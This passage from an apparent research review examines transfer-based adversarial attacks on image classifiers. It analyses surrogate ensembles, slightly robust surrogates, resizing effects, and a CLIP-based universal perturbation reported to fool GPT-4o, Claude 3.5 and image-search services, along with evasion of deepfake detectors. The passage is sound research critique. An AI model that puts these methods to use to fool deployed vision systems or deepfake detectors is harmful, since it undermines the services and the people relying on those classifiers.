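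*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, from a rival group, reports less favourable results for checkpoints. It tests seven checkpoints from each of the same four mixed surrogates, attacking at 8/255. With I-FGSM, the 28 checkpoints reached 32.9% on ViTs and 42.3% on CNNs, well ahead of a plain average of the four finished models but only 0.3 and 3.6 points ahead of SMER, which needs no checkpoints. With momentum and random resizing, the checkpoints reached 60.3% and 69.0%, still ahead of the plain average but about 10 points behind SMER on both ViTs and CNNs. The checkpoints' lead over the plain average on CNNs fell from 15 points to 5.5, perhaps because random resizing already provides some of the same variety.

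Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a theoretical reason to combine checkpoints with different architectures. They derive an upper limit on how badly an adversarial image does, on average, against the population of possible targets:

target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness penalty + η · D(targets, surrogates) + constant

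Risk is the average loss the attacker tries to minimize, and it is lowest when every model is fooled. The sharpness penalty is small if the attack still works after a slight change to the image. D measures how much the surrogate population differs from the target population, and η is its weight. The attacker can't calculate D without knowing the targets, so Zheng and colleagues recommend surrogates that vary both between groups of models and within each group.

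Suppose an image's loss is 4 and 6 on two checkpoints of a CNN, and 1 and 3 on two checkpoints of a ViT. The variance of the four losses is 3.25, of which 2.25 comes from the difference between the two families' averages (5 and 2) and 1 from differences between checkpoints of the same model. An attacker who uses only the CNN's checkpoints loses the variance between families. Zheng and colleagues therefore save checkpoints from convolutional and transformer-like networks, with and without adversarial training. However, the formula only gives a bound, and lowering it doesn't guarantee a better attack.

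### Surrogates trained on other images

In most transfer experiments, the surrogates and the target are trained on the same images. In practice, an attacker often knows what kind of model a company uses but lacks its private data. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) hypothesizes that surrogates trained on a standard dataset match targets better than surrogates trained on an altered version of it, even when the target was trained on different data.

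Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how many classes the surrogate and target had in common and whether they shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images in those classes. Both models had the same ResNet design and training sets of equal size. They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The table gives the correlation of success with each kind of overlap.

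| Dataset | Shared images | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with small images, attacks worked better the more training images the surrogate and target shared. On CIFAR-10, they worked somewhat better when the models shared fewer. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so what a network learns about a class may depend more on the particular images it saw. These trends are measured as correlations, which show how consistent a trend is, not its size. The attacks also used a perturbation budget of 0.3, about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the success rates aren't comparable to those in other papers.

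Richards and colleagues have no theory for the negative correlation with shared classes on CIFAR-100, but they found a way to make results more predictable. An ordinary attack may push an image towards a similar class that the target doesn't have, such as another breed of dog. Their masked attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, calculates a change to the image, and averages the changes over 100 such selections at every step, so the perturbation can't rely on any one class. With masking, the number of shared classes hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images.

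Li and colleagues found that overlap between the surrogate's and targets' training data had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. When they trained the surrogate on 5,000 images and the targets on the other 45,000, the checkpoint attack succeeded 98.4% of the time. The rate was the same when the surrogate used 5,000 images in the standard setting, where the training data overlap. The small drop from 99.9% with the full dataset seems to come from the smaller number of images rather than the lack of overlap. When the surrogate learned the same ten classes from reduced ImageNet pictures, the rate was 98.2%. All these rates are close to 100%, so a weaker attack or a smaller budget might well have revealed a difference.

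Training a ResNet-18 surrogate on half the ImageNet images lowered the average attack success rate on eight targets from 61.2% to 58.9%. An attacker with less data therefore loses little, at least if the data comes from the same source.

*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) describes surrogates that learn, without labels, to restore images altered by an attack. The training images can come from another domain, such as paintings for an attack on ImageNet models, and the paper reports that the method remains effective with only two training images.

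*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tests five detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or fake, on two datasets. It seems to vary data and architecture separately, using a scheme from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) that sorts attacks by whether attacker and defender have the same data source, architecture and class balance. The table gives average success rates in percent, at a perturbation budget of 9/255, for PGD (projected gradient descent), FGSM (a single-step attack) and FPBA (which works on both pixels and frequencies).

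| Pictures attacked | Surrogate | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Same detector as target | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| FaceForensics++ | Another detector | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Same detector as target | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Another detector | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

In Serrano and colleagues' experiment, every surrogate and target was trained on FaceForensics++ and only the attacked images changed, so the experiment can't support their conclusion that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution. In the third row, the surrogate and the target are the same trained network, so the attacker has white-box access and PGD should succeed almost every time. It succeeded 65.1% of the time, which suggests that something other than transfer lowers the rates on Celeb-DF-V2.

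The benchmark is more informative about architecture. On FaceForensics++, PGD lost 10 points and FPBA lost 26 when another detector was used as the surrogate. On Celeb-DF-V2, neither lost any. None of the five detectors is a ViT, so these comparisons are all between largely convolutional designs.

### Image-text models as surrogates

OpenAI trained CLIP on image-text pairs collected from the internet instead of a fixed list of labels. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder does the same for a phrase. Training made the lists for matching pictures and phrases more similar. CLIP can therefore classify pictures into any set of categories by choosing the category name whose list is closest to the picture's, which makes it a possible surrogate for many different targets.

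Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, built an attack called UnivIntruder on a single public CLIP model, without the target's training data. It produces one perturbation that, added to many different pictures, makes targets return a label chosen in advance. The attacker needs the names of the target's labels and some public pictures, which can be of other things. For each picture x, with altered version x̂, the attack compares two directions:

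image direction = E(x̂) − E(x)

text direction = T(name of chosen label) − T(name of original label)

E and T are the image and text encoders. The attack adjusts the perturbation until the image direction is closer to the text direction for the chosen label than to those for the other labels. Subtracting the clean image's encoding removes much of what is specific to the public images. Random scaling, rotation and shifts at each step keep the perturbation from overfitting to CLIP.

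Across 85 models, the attack succeeded up to 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. Its success rate was up to 84% on commercial image search and up to 80% on the 2024 chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. These are best-case figures, but they show that an attacker can do well without matching the target's training set. In the 2016 tests by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, targeted images built on one network almost never transferred, even though the surrogates and targets had the same training data.

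CLIP's training pictures cover most everyday objects, so it has learned the categories in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 even if it never saw those datasets. Successful attacks that use CLIP therefore don't show that training data is unimportant. For categories CLIP didn't know, Xu and colleagues gave the attack as few as four example pictures per class, and it still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Isolating the effect of the data would require running the same attack on a CLIP image encoder and on an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture.

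The images the attacker uses to build the perturbation matter less than the surrogate. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations built on CLIP encoders to attack other CLIP models. Replacing ImageNet images with images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, lowered the average success rate on eight classification tasks only slightly, from 69.2% to 65.4%. The researchers conclude that transfer depends mainly on the choice of encoders.

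ImageNet surrogates also help against CLIP. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates to choose better search directions in attacks that query the target for its final label. A ResNet-50 and four transformers trained on ImageNet improved the attack on a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 image encoder. Because the attack also relies on queries, this result doesn't show how often a perturbation from those surrogates would fool CLIP without them.

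## Adversarially trained models as surrogates

Adversarial training is a defence, but attacks crafted on a network with a small amount of it often transfer far better than attacks crafted on an ordinary network of the same design, even from a CNN to a ViT. With too much adversarial training, this advantage shrinks and can disappear.

The training solves one problem inside another:

min over weights θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

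The inner part of adversarial training is an attack, which looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network still labels the altered image correctly. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran seven attack steps on each image when training their CIFAR-10 models, so each training step took about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

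The ε in this formula is the training ε, which is separate from the perturbation budget of any later attack. Some researchers cap the change to each pixel value, while others, including Springer and colleagues, cap the total length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so changing all of them by 0.5/255 gives a total length of about 0.76. A total length of 0.1, spread evenly, changes each value by only a fifteenth of 1/255.

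A slightly robust model has a training ε of at most 1/255 per pixel, or at most 1 in total length. A strongly robust one has at least 4/255 per pixel, or at least 3 in total length. Strong robustness lowers accuracy on clean images. *The Scissors Effect* cites a ResNet-50 with a training ε of 8/255 that labels 54.5% of them correctly, 21.6 percentage points fewer than the standard version.

### Smoother gradients that match the target less well

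*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* splits the loss in adversarial training into the ordinary loss and the extra loss that the attack causes. Near a minimum of the loss, the extra part is approximately

½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the greatest curvature of the loss around the image. Training therefore penalizes curvature, and doubling ε quadruples the penalty. With less curvature, the gradient changes less as the image changes, so an attack that takes many small steps keeps moving in roughly the same direction.

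*The Scissors Effect* measures this steadiness by adding random noise of up to 1/255 to a picture and computing the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after. The average was 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for two robust ones. Among the standard models, ViT-B/16 had the steadiest gradients (0.90) and Swin-B the least steady (0.36), which fits ViT-B/16's strength and Swin-B's weakness as surrogates. But steady gradients alone don't make a good surrogate, since VGG-16 scored 0.84 and is a poor surrogate against transformers.

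The attack must also move the input in a direction that raises the target's loss. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* finds that as the training ε grows, the surrogate's curvature falls quickly and then levels off, while its gradients keep becoming less similar to the target's. This would explain why transfer improves at a small training ε and worsens at a large one.

The proposed reason for the loss of similarity is that adversarial images lie outside the range of natural images, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target did. Four kinds of data augmentation, which also change the training data, all lowered similarity and transfer. This only partly supports the explanation, because on CIFAR-10 most of them also made the surrogate's loss less smooth.

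If smoothness is what helps, an attacker could get it without training on adversarial images. The paper combines two such methods, one that looks for weights around which the loss stays low and one that penalizes strong responses to pixel changes. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks on four CNNs succeeded on average 55% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 57% with an adversarially trained one and 81% with one trained using both methods. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the averages at 8/255 were 27%, 58% and 77%. Adversarial training may therefore be an inefficient way to make a good surrogate, although an attacker can use public robust models without having to train them.

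### Slightly robust surrogates against CNNs and ViTs

Springer and colleagues attacked ImageNet models using ten versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates, each trained with a different ℓ2 bound ε between 0 and 5. They assigned a random wrong target label to each of 1,000 images, all from different classes. The attack ran for 300 steps with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, within a perturbation budget of 16/255.

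The table gives the percentage of images that received the chosen label. The CNN column averages eight targets. The other two columns are for a ViT-B/32 and CLIP, whose image encoder is also a ViT-B/32.

| Training ε (total length) | Eight CNNs | ViT-B/32 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Adversarially training a CNN surrogate with ε = 0.1 raised the attack's success rate on the ViT more than eightfold. The best surrogate for attacking transformers was somewhat more robust than the best one for attacking CNNs. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 increased the success rate by 15 points on CLIP but lowered it by 15 points on the CNNs, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's family has to compromise.

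The choice of attack loss mattered less with robust surrogates. With the standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, replacing cross-entropy with a loss that only raises the chosen label's logit increased the average success rate on CNNs from 13% to 43%. With a surrogate adversarially trained at ε = 1, the same change lowered it from 61% to 57%, though it still helped against the ViT and CLIP.

Springer and colleagues argue that slightly robust networks rely on features that all other networks share to some extent. To test this, they altered an image until the ResNet-50's last-layer features resembled those of a second image, then checked whether the target's features had also moved towards those of the second image. With the ViT as the target, the cosine similarity was 0.07 for the standard surrogate, 0.21 at a training ε of 0.5, and 0.09 at 5. The success rates rise and fall in the same way, but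 0.21 is still low, so the two models' features overlap only partly.

The experiment used only ResNet-50 surrogates and no ensembles, so it shows that slight robustness helps a CNN fool ViTs, but not whether it would help a ViT surrogate as much.

### When random resizing helps and when it hurts

Random resizing is nearly a default in transfer attacks. *The Scissors Effect*, from June 2026, tested it separately on standard and robust surrogates. The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, ten attack steps with momentum and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The robust surrogate was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with ε = 4/255. The table gives success rates in percent over all images, including those the target mislabels without an attack.

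| Surrogate | Resizing | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| Standard | Yes | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 |
| Robust | No | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Robust | Yes | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |

Resizing improved attacks from the standard CNN by about 15 points on average and weakened attacks from the robust CNN by about 10. The robust CNN still beat the standard one on all four targets when neither used resizing, and on three of the four when both did. Against ViT-B/16, the robust CNN without resizing was more than twice as effective as the standard CNN.

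A second experiment varied only the training ε, using 500 pictures and Swin-B as the target.

| Training ε (per pixel) | Momentum | Momentum and resizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 |

The best result came from the smallest amount of robustness tested, so the optimum could be even lower. Without resizing, the 8/255 surrogate was barely better than the standard one, and with resizing it was much worse. Against ViT-B/16, resizing made no clear difference at 0.5/255 or 1/255 and made results worse at 2/255 and above.

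Tang and colleagues' mixed set of two CNNs and two ViTs fooled Swin-B 66.7% of the time at the same budget, so one slightly robust CNN may match a mixed ensemble. But the two tests used different software and probably different images, and these differences matter a lot. In *The Scissors Effect*, nominally the same attack from the robust ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B 68.6% of the time in one software library and 42.2% in another. The standard surrogate's rate also fell, from 40.9% to 23.9%, so the robust one still transferred better.

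Adding resizing to ten attacks on Swin-B weakened all ten when crafted on the robust surrogate and strengthened nine when crafted on the standard one. But six of the ten drops were under two points, and the attacks share the same images and models, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

Results outside ImageNet are also less favourable to robust surrogates. On CIFAR-10, attacks from two robust surrogates fooled standard CNNs only 29% and 25% of the time, compared with 84% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The two robust models were probably strongly robust, since 8/255 is the usual training ε on CIFAR-10. Resizing lowered their success rates by another 7 to 8 points. On CIFAR-100, resizing made almost no difference for any surrogate.

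### The proposed cause

According to *The Scissors Effect*, averaging gradients over differently resized copies of an image removes random noise, but resizing also blurs the image and turns the gradient away from its original direction. Suppose the useful part of a gradient at some pixel is +1 and the noise is typically ±5, as it might be in a standard surrogate. Averaging 20 copies with independent noise reduces the noise to about ±1.1, close to the size of the useful part. If the noise is only ±0.1, as in a robust surrogate, averaging has little noise to remove, but resizing still changes the gradient's direction.

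Measurements on real gradients mostly fit this account. With 20 resized copies, the variance of the averaged gradient was 6% of the original noise variance for the standard ResNet-50 and 138% for the robust one. Resizing moved the gradient by about the same amount in both models, a little over 90% of the gradient's length. In separate tests of resizing and shifting, robust surrogates lost 9.7 points from resizing and only 2.3 from shifting.

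The ResNet-50 with a training ε of 8/255 doesn't fit this explanation. Its gradients were as noisy as a standard model's, and resizing reduced the noise to 3%, but resizing still lowered its success rate by 6.6 points. The attack also uses one resized copy per step, not 20, so the measurements describe the surrogates better than they describe the attack. The paper therefore presents the explanation as a possible one.

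### Resizing in an ensemble with both kinds of surrogate

*The Scissors Effect* tested no ensembles, but its results suggest that resizing the input would help the standard surrogates in a mixed ensemble and hurt the robust ones. The usual attack resizes the image once and gives the same copy to every surrogate, so the overall effect would depend on how much each group contributes to the combined gradient.

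An attack could avoid this by resizing the picture only for the standard surrogates. This would be easy in methods such as SMER, which use one surrogate at a time. But it might not recover the full benefit, because each surrogate's step changes the picture that the next one receives.

The attacker also needs to know which surrogates to treat as robust. The paper's rule turns resizing off when the steadiness score is above 0.92. It predicted the direction of the effect for all seven ImageNet surrogates not used to develop it, though one of the seven effects was too small to distinguish from zero. Over 27 combinations of model and dataset, the rule was right 21 times. Checking whether the model was adversarially trained was also right 21 times, so an attacker who knows how each surrogate was trained doesn't need the score.

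### Four standard ResNets and two robust models

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* tested a mixed ensemble of six surrogates in 2023: four standard ResNets, a robust ResNet-50 and a robust XCiT-S12, a transformer whose attention relates channels instead of patches. The attacks used ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255 against 31 targets, of which 16 were standard models, 8 were adversarially trained and 7 used other defences.

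The paper's attack, CWA, has an alignment part that steps through the surrogates one at a time and scales each gradient to the same length. With momentum, CWA beat the plain momentum average by about 30 points on the strongest defences. CWA combined with SSA, an attack that randomly alters the image's frequencies, fooled most of the standard targets more than 99% of the time.

The paper repeated the test with only four standard ResNets as surrogates. The table averages those results by type of target and leaves out AlexNet, an old CNN. The early adversarially trained models date from 2016 and 2018, and the later ones from 2019 to 2023.

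| Attack from four standard ResNets | 12 standard CNNs | 3 standard transformers | 2 early adversarially trained models | 6 later adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 85.9 | 58.3 | 46.9 | 30.8 |
| Momentum and CWA | 95.0 | 53.1 | 49.3 | 32.5 |
| SSA | 97.5 | 84.1 | 79.6 | 39.0 |
| SSA and CWA | 99.1 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 36.9 |

SSA with CWA was the best attack only on the standard CNNs, although the paper concludes that it is still the best in this setting. On the transformers and on both groups of adversarially trained models, SSA did better without CWA. On the six later models, a single large gradient step (32.8% success) did as well as CWA with momentum, which suggests that many of the counted successes are images that the targets mislabel without any attack.

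### Where the gain comes from

The optimization method can't be the whole explanation, because with only standard ResNets as surrogates, CWA raised the success rate by less than two points on the later robust models and lowered it by five on transformers. With the two robust surrogates in the set, CWA with momentum fooled ViT-B/16 about 90% of the time, up from 46.6%, and XCiT-L12, a robust transformer, about 70% of the time, up from 18.2%.

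The robust members alone don't explain the gain either. The plain momentum attack, averaged over all six surrogates, fooled ViT-B/16 only about 60% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the four ResNets. On XCiT-L12, no attack without CWA's alignment component succeeded more than about 41% of the time.

The two seem to depend on each other, probably because of the size of the gradients. Adversarial training flattens the loss, so a robust surrogate's gradient is probably smaller than a standard model's, and four standard ResNets can outweigh it in a plain average. Scaling every gradient to the same length prevents this. If that is the reason, a simpler method that only rescales the gradients might achieve much of the gain, but the paper didn't test one.

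It is harder to tell whether robustness or the second architecture matters more. The paper attributes the result on ViT-B/16 to that model's similarity to XCiT-S12, since both are transformers. But in *The Scissors Effect*, attacks made with only a robust ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 82.3% of the time, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. A robust CNN therefore seems able to produce most of the gain on ViT-B/16 without a transformer.

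XCiT-L12, by contrast, is a larger version of XCiT-S12 and comes from the same study of how to train robust transformers, so the similarity between the two models probably explains much of this result. The robust ResNets among the targets are also closely related to one of the surrogates.

Neither ensemble separates the two explanations, because the larger one adds a robust CNN and a robust transformer together. An experiment could add one at a time, along with a standard XCiT-S12, and keep the number of surrogates equal. It should also include a slightly robust ResNet-50, since the results on Swin-B suggest that it would transfer much better to standard targets than a strongly robust one.

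### Targets that only look robust

Success rates on "defence models" depend heavily on which models a paper counts as defences. Some papers include ordinary networks. Zou and colleagues (2025) include Inception-v4, a standard CNN, and fooling it shows nothing about robustness.

The seven other defences in *Rethinking Model Ensemble* have a similar problem. Six of them process the image and then pass it to a ResNet-50, and the surrogates also include a ResNet-50. Basic I-FGSM using the four standard ResNets as surrogates already fooled four of the six defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing and padding, 97% to 98% of the time, so CWA's 100% on those four is only a small improvement.

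Early adversarial training is also weak. One of the two early models in the table was trained on adversarial images made with a single gradient step, and the other partly on adversarial images made on different networks. SSA from standard ResNets fooled these two models 79.6% of the time, about twice its rate on the six later models. The average over all eight is 49%, which overstates the rate on the later models by ten points.

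Attacks from standard surrogates rarely fool properly robust targets. In *The Scissors Effect*, attacks from four such surrogates fooled a robust CIFAR-10 model on 1.7% to 2.9% of the images that both surrogate and target had labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark supports this less directly, since a stronger attack raised the success rate on its adversarially trained model by less than one percentage point.

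Robust surrogates also help against adversarially trained targets, but the best amount of robustness is different. Springer and colleagues found that targeted images from a standard ResNet-50 failed against CNNs trained with an L2 ε of 3, and that success rose as the surrogate became more robust. Resizing also stops being harmful against robust targets. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a robust surrogate's success by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 but did not lower it against a robust target.

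The attack budget also matters. Robust ImageNet models are usually trained at ε = 4/255, so an attack at 16/255 can change each pixel four times as much as the target was trained to resist. When *Rethinking Model Ensemble* lowered the budget to 4/255, CWA's average lead over earlier attacks was only about 5 points against adversarially trained models.

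## Tests on targets unlike any surrogate

Papers on transfer attacks usually call any target that isn't one of the surrogates "unseen" or "black-box", but these terms cover very different situations. If an attacker holds ResNet-18, then ResNet-50 is only a larger version of the same design. A DenseNet is a new design but still a convolutional network, and a ViT belongs to a new family. With a commercial image service, the attacker may not know the design, the training data or even the list of labels.

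### How unfamiliar the usual targets are

The table sorts the targets of six papers by how closely they are related to the surrogates, leaving out models with added defences. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses the most surrogates at once, with 20 models, only one of which is a ViT. BiT and the wide ResNets count as new designs here, although both derive from ResNet.

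| Paper | Surrogates | Other sizes of a surrogate's design | New designs, same family | New families | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | ResNet-50, ViT-B, DeiT-B | BiT-101, WRN101-2, Swin-S | None | None |
| Tang and colleagues | The same four | ResNet-50, ViT-B, DeiT-B | BiT-101, WRN50-2, Swin-B | None | None |
| *Ensemble Non-Attention* | The same four | ResNet-50, ResNet-152, ViT-B, DeiT-B | 13 others, including Swin-B | None | Google, Alibaba, Baidu |
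| Cai and colleagues | 19 CNNs, ViT-B/16 | 8, including VGG-19 and ViT-L/16 | MobileNetV2 | None | Google |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 CNNs | ResNet-v2-152 | Inception-v4 | ViT-B, Swin-B | Google, Baidu, Qwen, ChatGLM |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 CNNs and 3 ViTs, one at a time (targets sorted here for ResNet-50) | None | VGG-16, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 | 7 ViTs, 4 spiking and 3 dynamic networks | None |

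None of the four papers that combined CNNs and ViTs in one ensemble tested a named model from a third family. In the main tests of Cai and colleagues, eight of the nine named targets are other sizes of designs already among the surrogates, so the paper's success rates of over 90% for targeted attacks mostly apply to targets that differ little from the surrogates.

However, a target that resembles a surrogate can still be hard to fool. The strongest attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, NAMEA with momentum and resizing, had ResNet-18 but no DenseNet among its surrogates, yet it fooled ResNet-152 68.4% of the time and DenseNet-169 89.4% of the time. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, ViT-L/16 was the hardest of six targets, although ViT-B/16 was a surrogate. Targeted attacks fooled ViT-L/16 18% of the time at the first try and 63% after a series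 of tries, compared with almost 100% for the five CNNs. The attack probably made little use of ViT-B/16, because it was one of 20 surrogates and the researchers had adjusted the surrogates' weights to fool VGG-19, a CNN.

Networks from outside both families can be easy or hard to fool. Yu and colleagues tested spiking networks, whose units send a signal only when their accumulated input passes a threshold. Momentum attacks built on ViT-B/16 succeeded 80.2% of the time against a spiking version of ResNet-34 and 62.7% of the time against ViT-S/16, a smaller version of the surrogate. Some of the successes against the spiking network may be mistakes it would make without the attack, because the researchers only required the surrogates to label the clean pictures correctly.

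They also tested dynamic networks, which first classify a shrunken copy of the image and then, if their confidence is still too low, process a series of smaller crops. Momentum attacks using ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled one such network only 18.0% of the time, although it was built from a ResNet-50. The researchers reported the setting in which most attacks did worst, so the figure is on the low side. Even so, knowing a system's internal design helps much less if the system processes its input in an unusual way.

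The kind of target can also change which attack is best. Yu and colleagues tested an attack called IR, which reduces interactions between pixels in the perturbation. Built on ResNet-50, it beat momentum on DenseNet-121 (77.2% against 67.1%) but lost to it on the spiking ResNet-34 (63.2% against 76.0%). An attacker who picks a method by its results on CNNs may therefore pick the wrong one for other kinds of target.

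### A test that separates the kinds of unfamiliarity

Comparing success rates on ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the two targets also differ in how hard they are to fool. A better test would keep the target fixed and change the surrogates.

One test could attack Swin-B with four surrogates, three of which are always the same CNNs. The fourth could be Swin-T, a ViT of another design, or another CNN. Replacing Swin-T with the other ViT would show what the attacker loses without a surrogate of the target's design, and replacing that ViT with a CNN would show what they lose without one from the target's family. As in any fair test of mixing, each comparison would use the same number of surrogates and gradient calculations, and the test would include several candidates of each kind and several targets. The candidates should also be similar in size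 and accuracy.

A test of mixed ensembles has to hold out an architecture family that is neither CNN nor ViT. MLP-Mixer and VMamba would both work, and researchers have already attacked them using single surrogates. The attacker should also choose step sizes and other settings on a separate group of targets, so that the held-out family doesn't influence the attack.

The closest published result is in the supplementary tests of *Ensemble Non-Attention*, which include four sets of three surrogates. Each set in the table differs from the one above it by one model. The table gives NAMEA's success rates in percent, using I-FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

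| Surrogates | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, DeiT-T | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-18, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 16.4 | 33.7 |
| ViT-T, DeiT-T, Swin-T | 49.7 | 34.4 |

Against Swin-B, using two ViTs of other designs instead of none gained the attacker only 7 points, while replacing ResNet-18 with Swin-T gained 33. Against ViT-B, the two small ViTs accounted for almost all of the gain, and Swin-T added less than a point. An attacker targeting a Swin therefore benefits mainly from having a Swin surrogate and little from having other ViTs. This fits the grouping by Hwang and colleagues, which put Swin and the plain ViTs in different groups.

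The evidence covers only two targets and one attack. The experiments also weren't designed to measure unfamiliarity, so the models removed from the set differ from row to row.

Yang and colleagues used nearly the same design, with a fixed core of three CNNs (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11) and a fourth surrogate of varying type. The base attack was the momentum method with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-B as the fourth surrogate raised the attack's success rate from 63.7% to 84.4% on DeiT-B and from 69.9% to 77.9% on PiT-B. The larger gain on DeiT-B is expected because it has the same architecture as ViT-B and differs only in training. PiT-B has a different architecture, so the 8-point gain there is a better estimate of how much a ViT surrogate helps against an unrelated ViT.

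Adding CaiT-S, another transformer, gave even higher success rates of 93.8% on DeiT-B and 84.0% on PiT-B. The choice of ViT therefore mattered about as much as including one. On CNN targets, adding ViT-B instead of ResNet-50 lowered the success rate by only 1.6 points on DPN-131 and barely changed it on MobileNetV2, so there was no sign here of the harm that mixing did on CIFAR-10.

### Drawing surrogates at random from a pool

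SEA, an attack by Yang and colleagues, uses a few surrogates drawn at random from 20 CNNs at each step, regardless of the image. When its targets are ViTs, no surrogate comes from the target's family.

They also compared sets of four CNNs that share a design with a set that has one CNN of each design. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of a plain average with momentum. Dual path networks (DPNs) combine the connections of ResNets and DenseNets.

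| Four surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 94.8 | 98.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| VGGs | (a surrogate) | 93.5 | 45.4 | 43.8 |
| DenseNets | 92.7 | (a surrogate) | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| DPNs | 84.8 | 94.6 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| One of each | 98.1 | 98.4 | 59.2 | 60.4 |

The set with one CNN of each design did best against both ViTs, but it beat the four DenseNets by only 0.9 points on ViT-B and 4.1 on Swin-B. The choice of design mattered more, since the DenseNets beat the VGGs by about 13 points. Mixing CNN designs is useful mainly because it guards against picking a poor one, and it helps far less against a ViT target than replacing one CNN with a ViT.

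Drawing three of the four surrogates at each step did about as well as using all four and took a quarter less computation. With the mixed set, the resulting attacks fooled ViT-B 58.0% of the time and Swin-B 61.0%.

Drawing four models per step from a pool of 20, SEA also beat more elaborate ways of combining gradients, at least when those were limited to four fixed models. It reached 77.3% on ViT-B, compared with 65.3% for SMER and 56.6% for AdaEA, and took 5.9 minutes per thousand images, compared with 92.9 for SMER. Part of that lead comes from having more models to draw on. Enlarging the pool helped less beyond 20 models, and the researchers tried no more than 40.

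When SEA took two models per step, random draws without repeats averaged 85.5%, while a method that learned which models to favour averaged 83.0%. The learned method may have kept choosing the same few models, which drawing without repeats prevents. This result is a reason to doubt rules that claim to pick surrogates better than chance, although the test covered only CNNs.

### Choosing surrogates by gradient similarity

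A more deliberate rule comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They attack object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, by designing a paint pattern for a car. The attack succeeds when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. They argue that surrogates with similar gradients waste effort on the same weaknesses, and they choose a set in three steps:

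1. Calculate each candidate's gradient on a sample of pictures, and the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of candidates.
2. Start with the pair that has the lowest similarity.
3. For each remaining candidate, find its highest similarity to any model already chosen. Add the candidate for which this figure is lowest, and repeat until the set is large enough.

With a set size of four, the rule selected two convolutional models, YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, Swin-T and ViTDet, although it does not require a balance between the families.

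The argument has the same gap as choosing surrogates by low mutual transfer, because a surrogate that is unlike the others may be just as unlike the target. Suppose an attacker adds up two surrogates' gradients, scaled to equal length. The cosine similarity between the sum and the target's gradient is

(c₁ + c₂) / √(2 + 2s)

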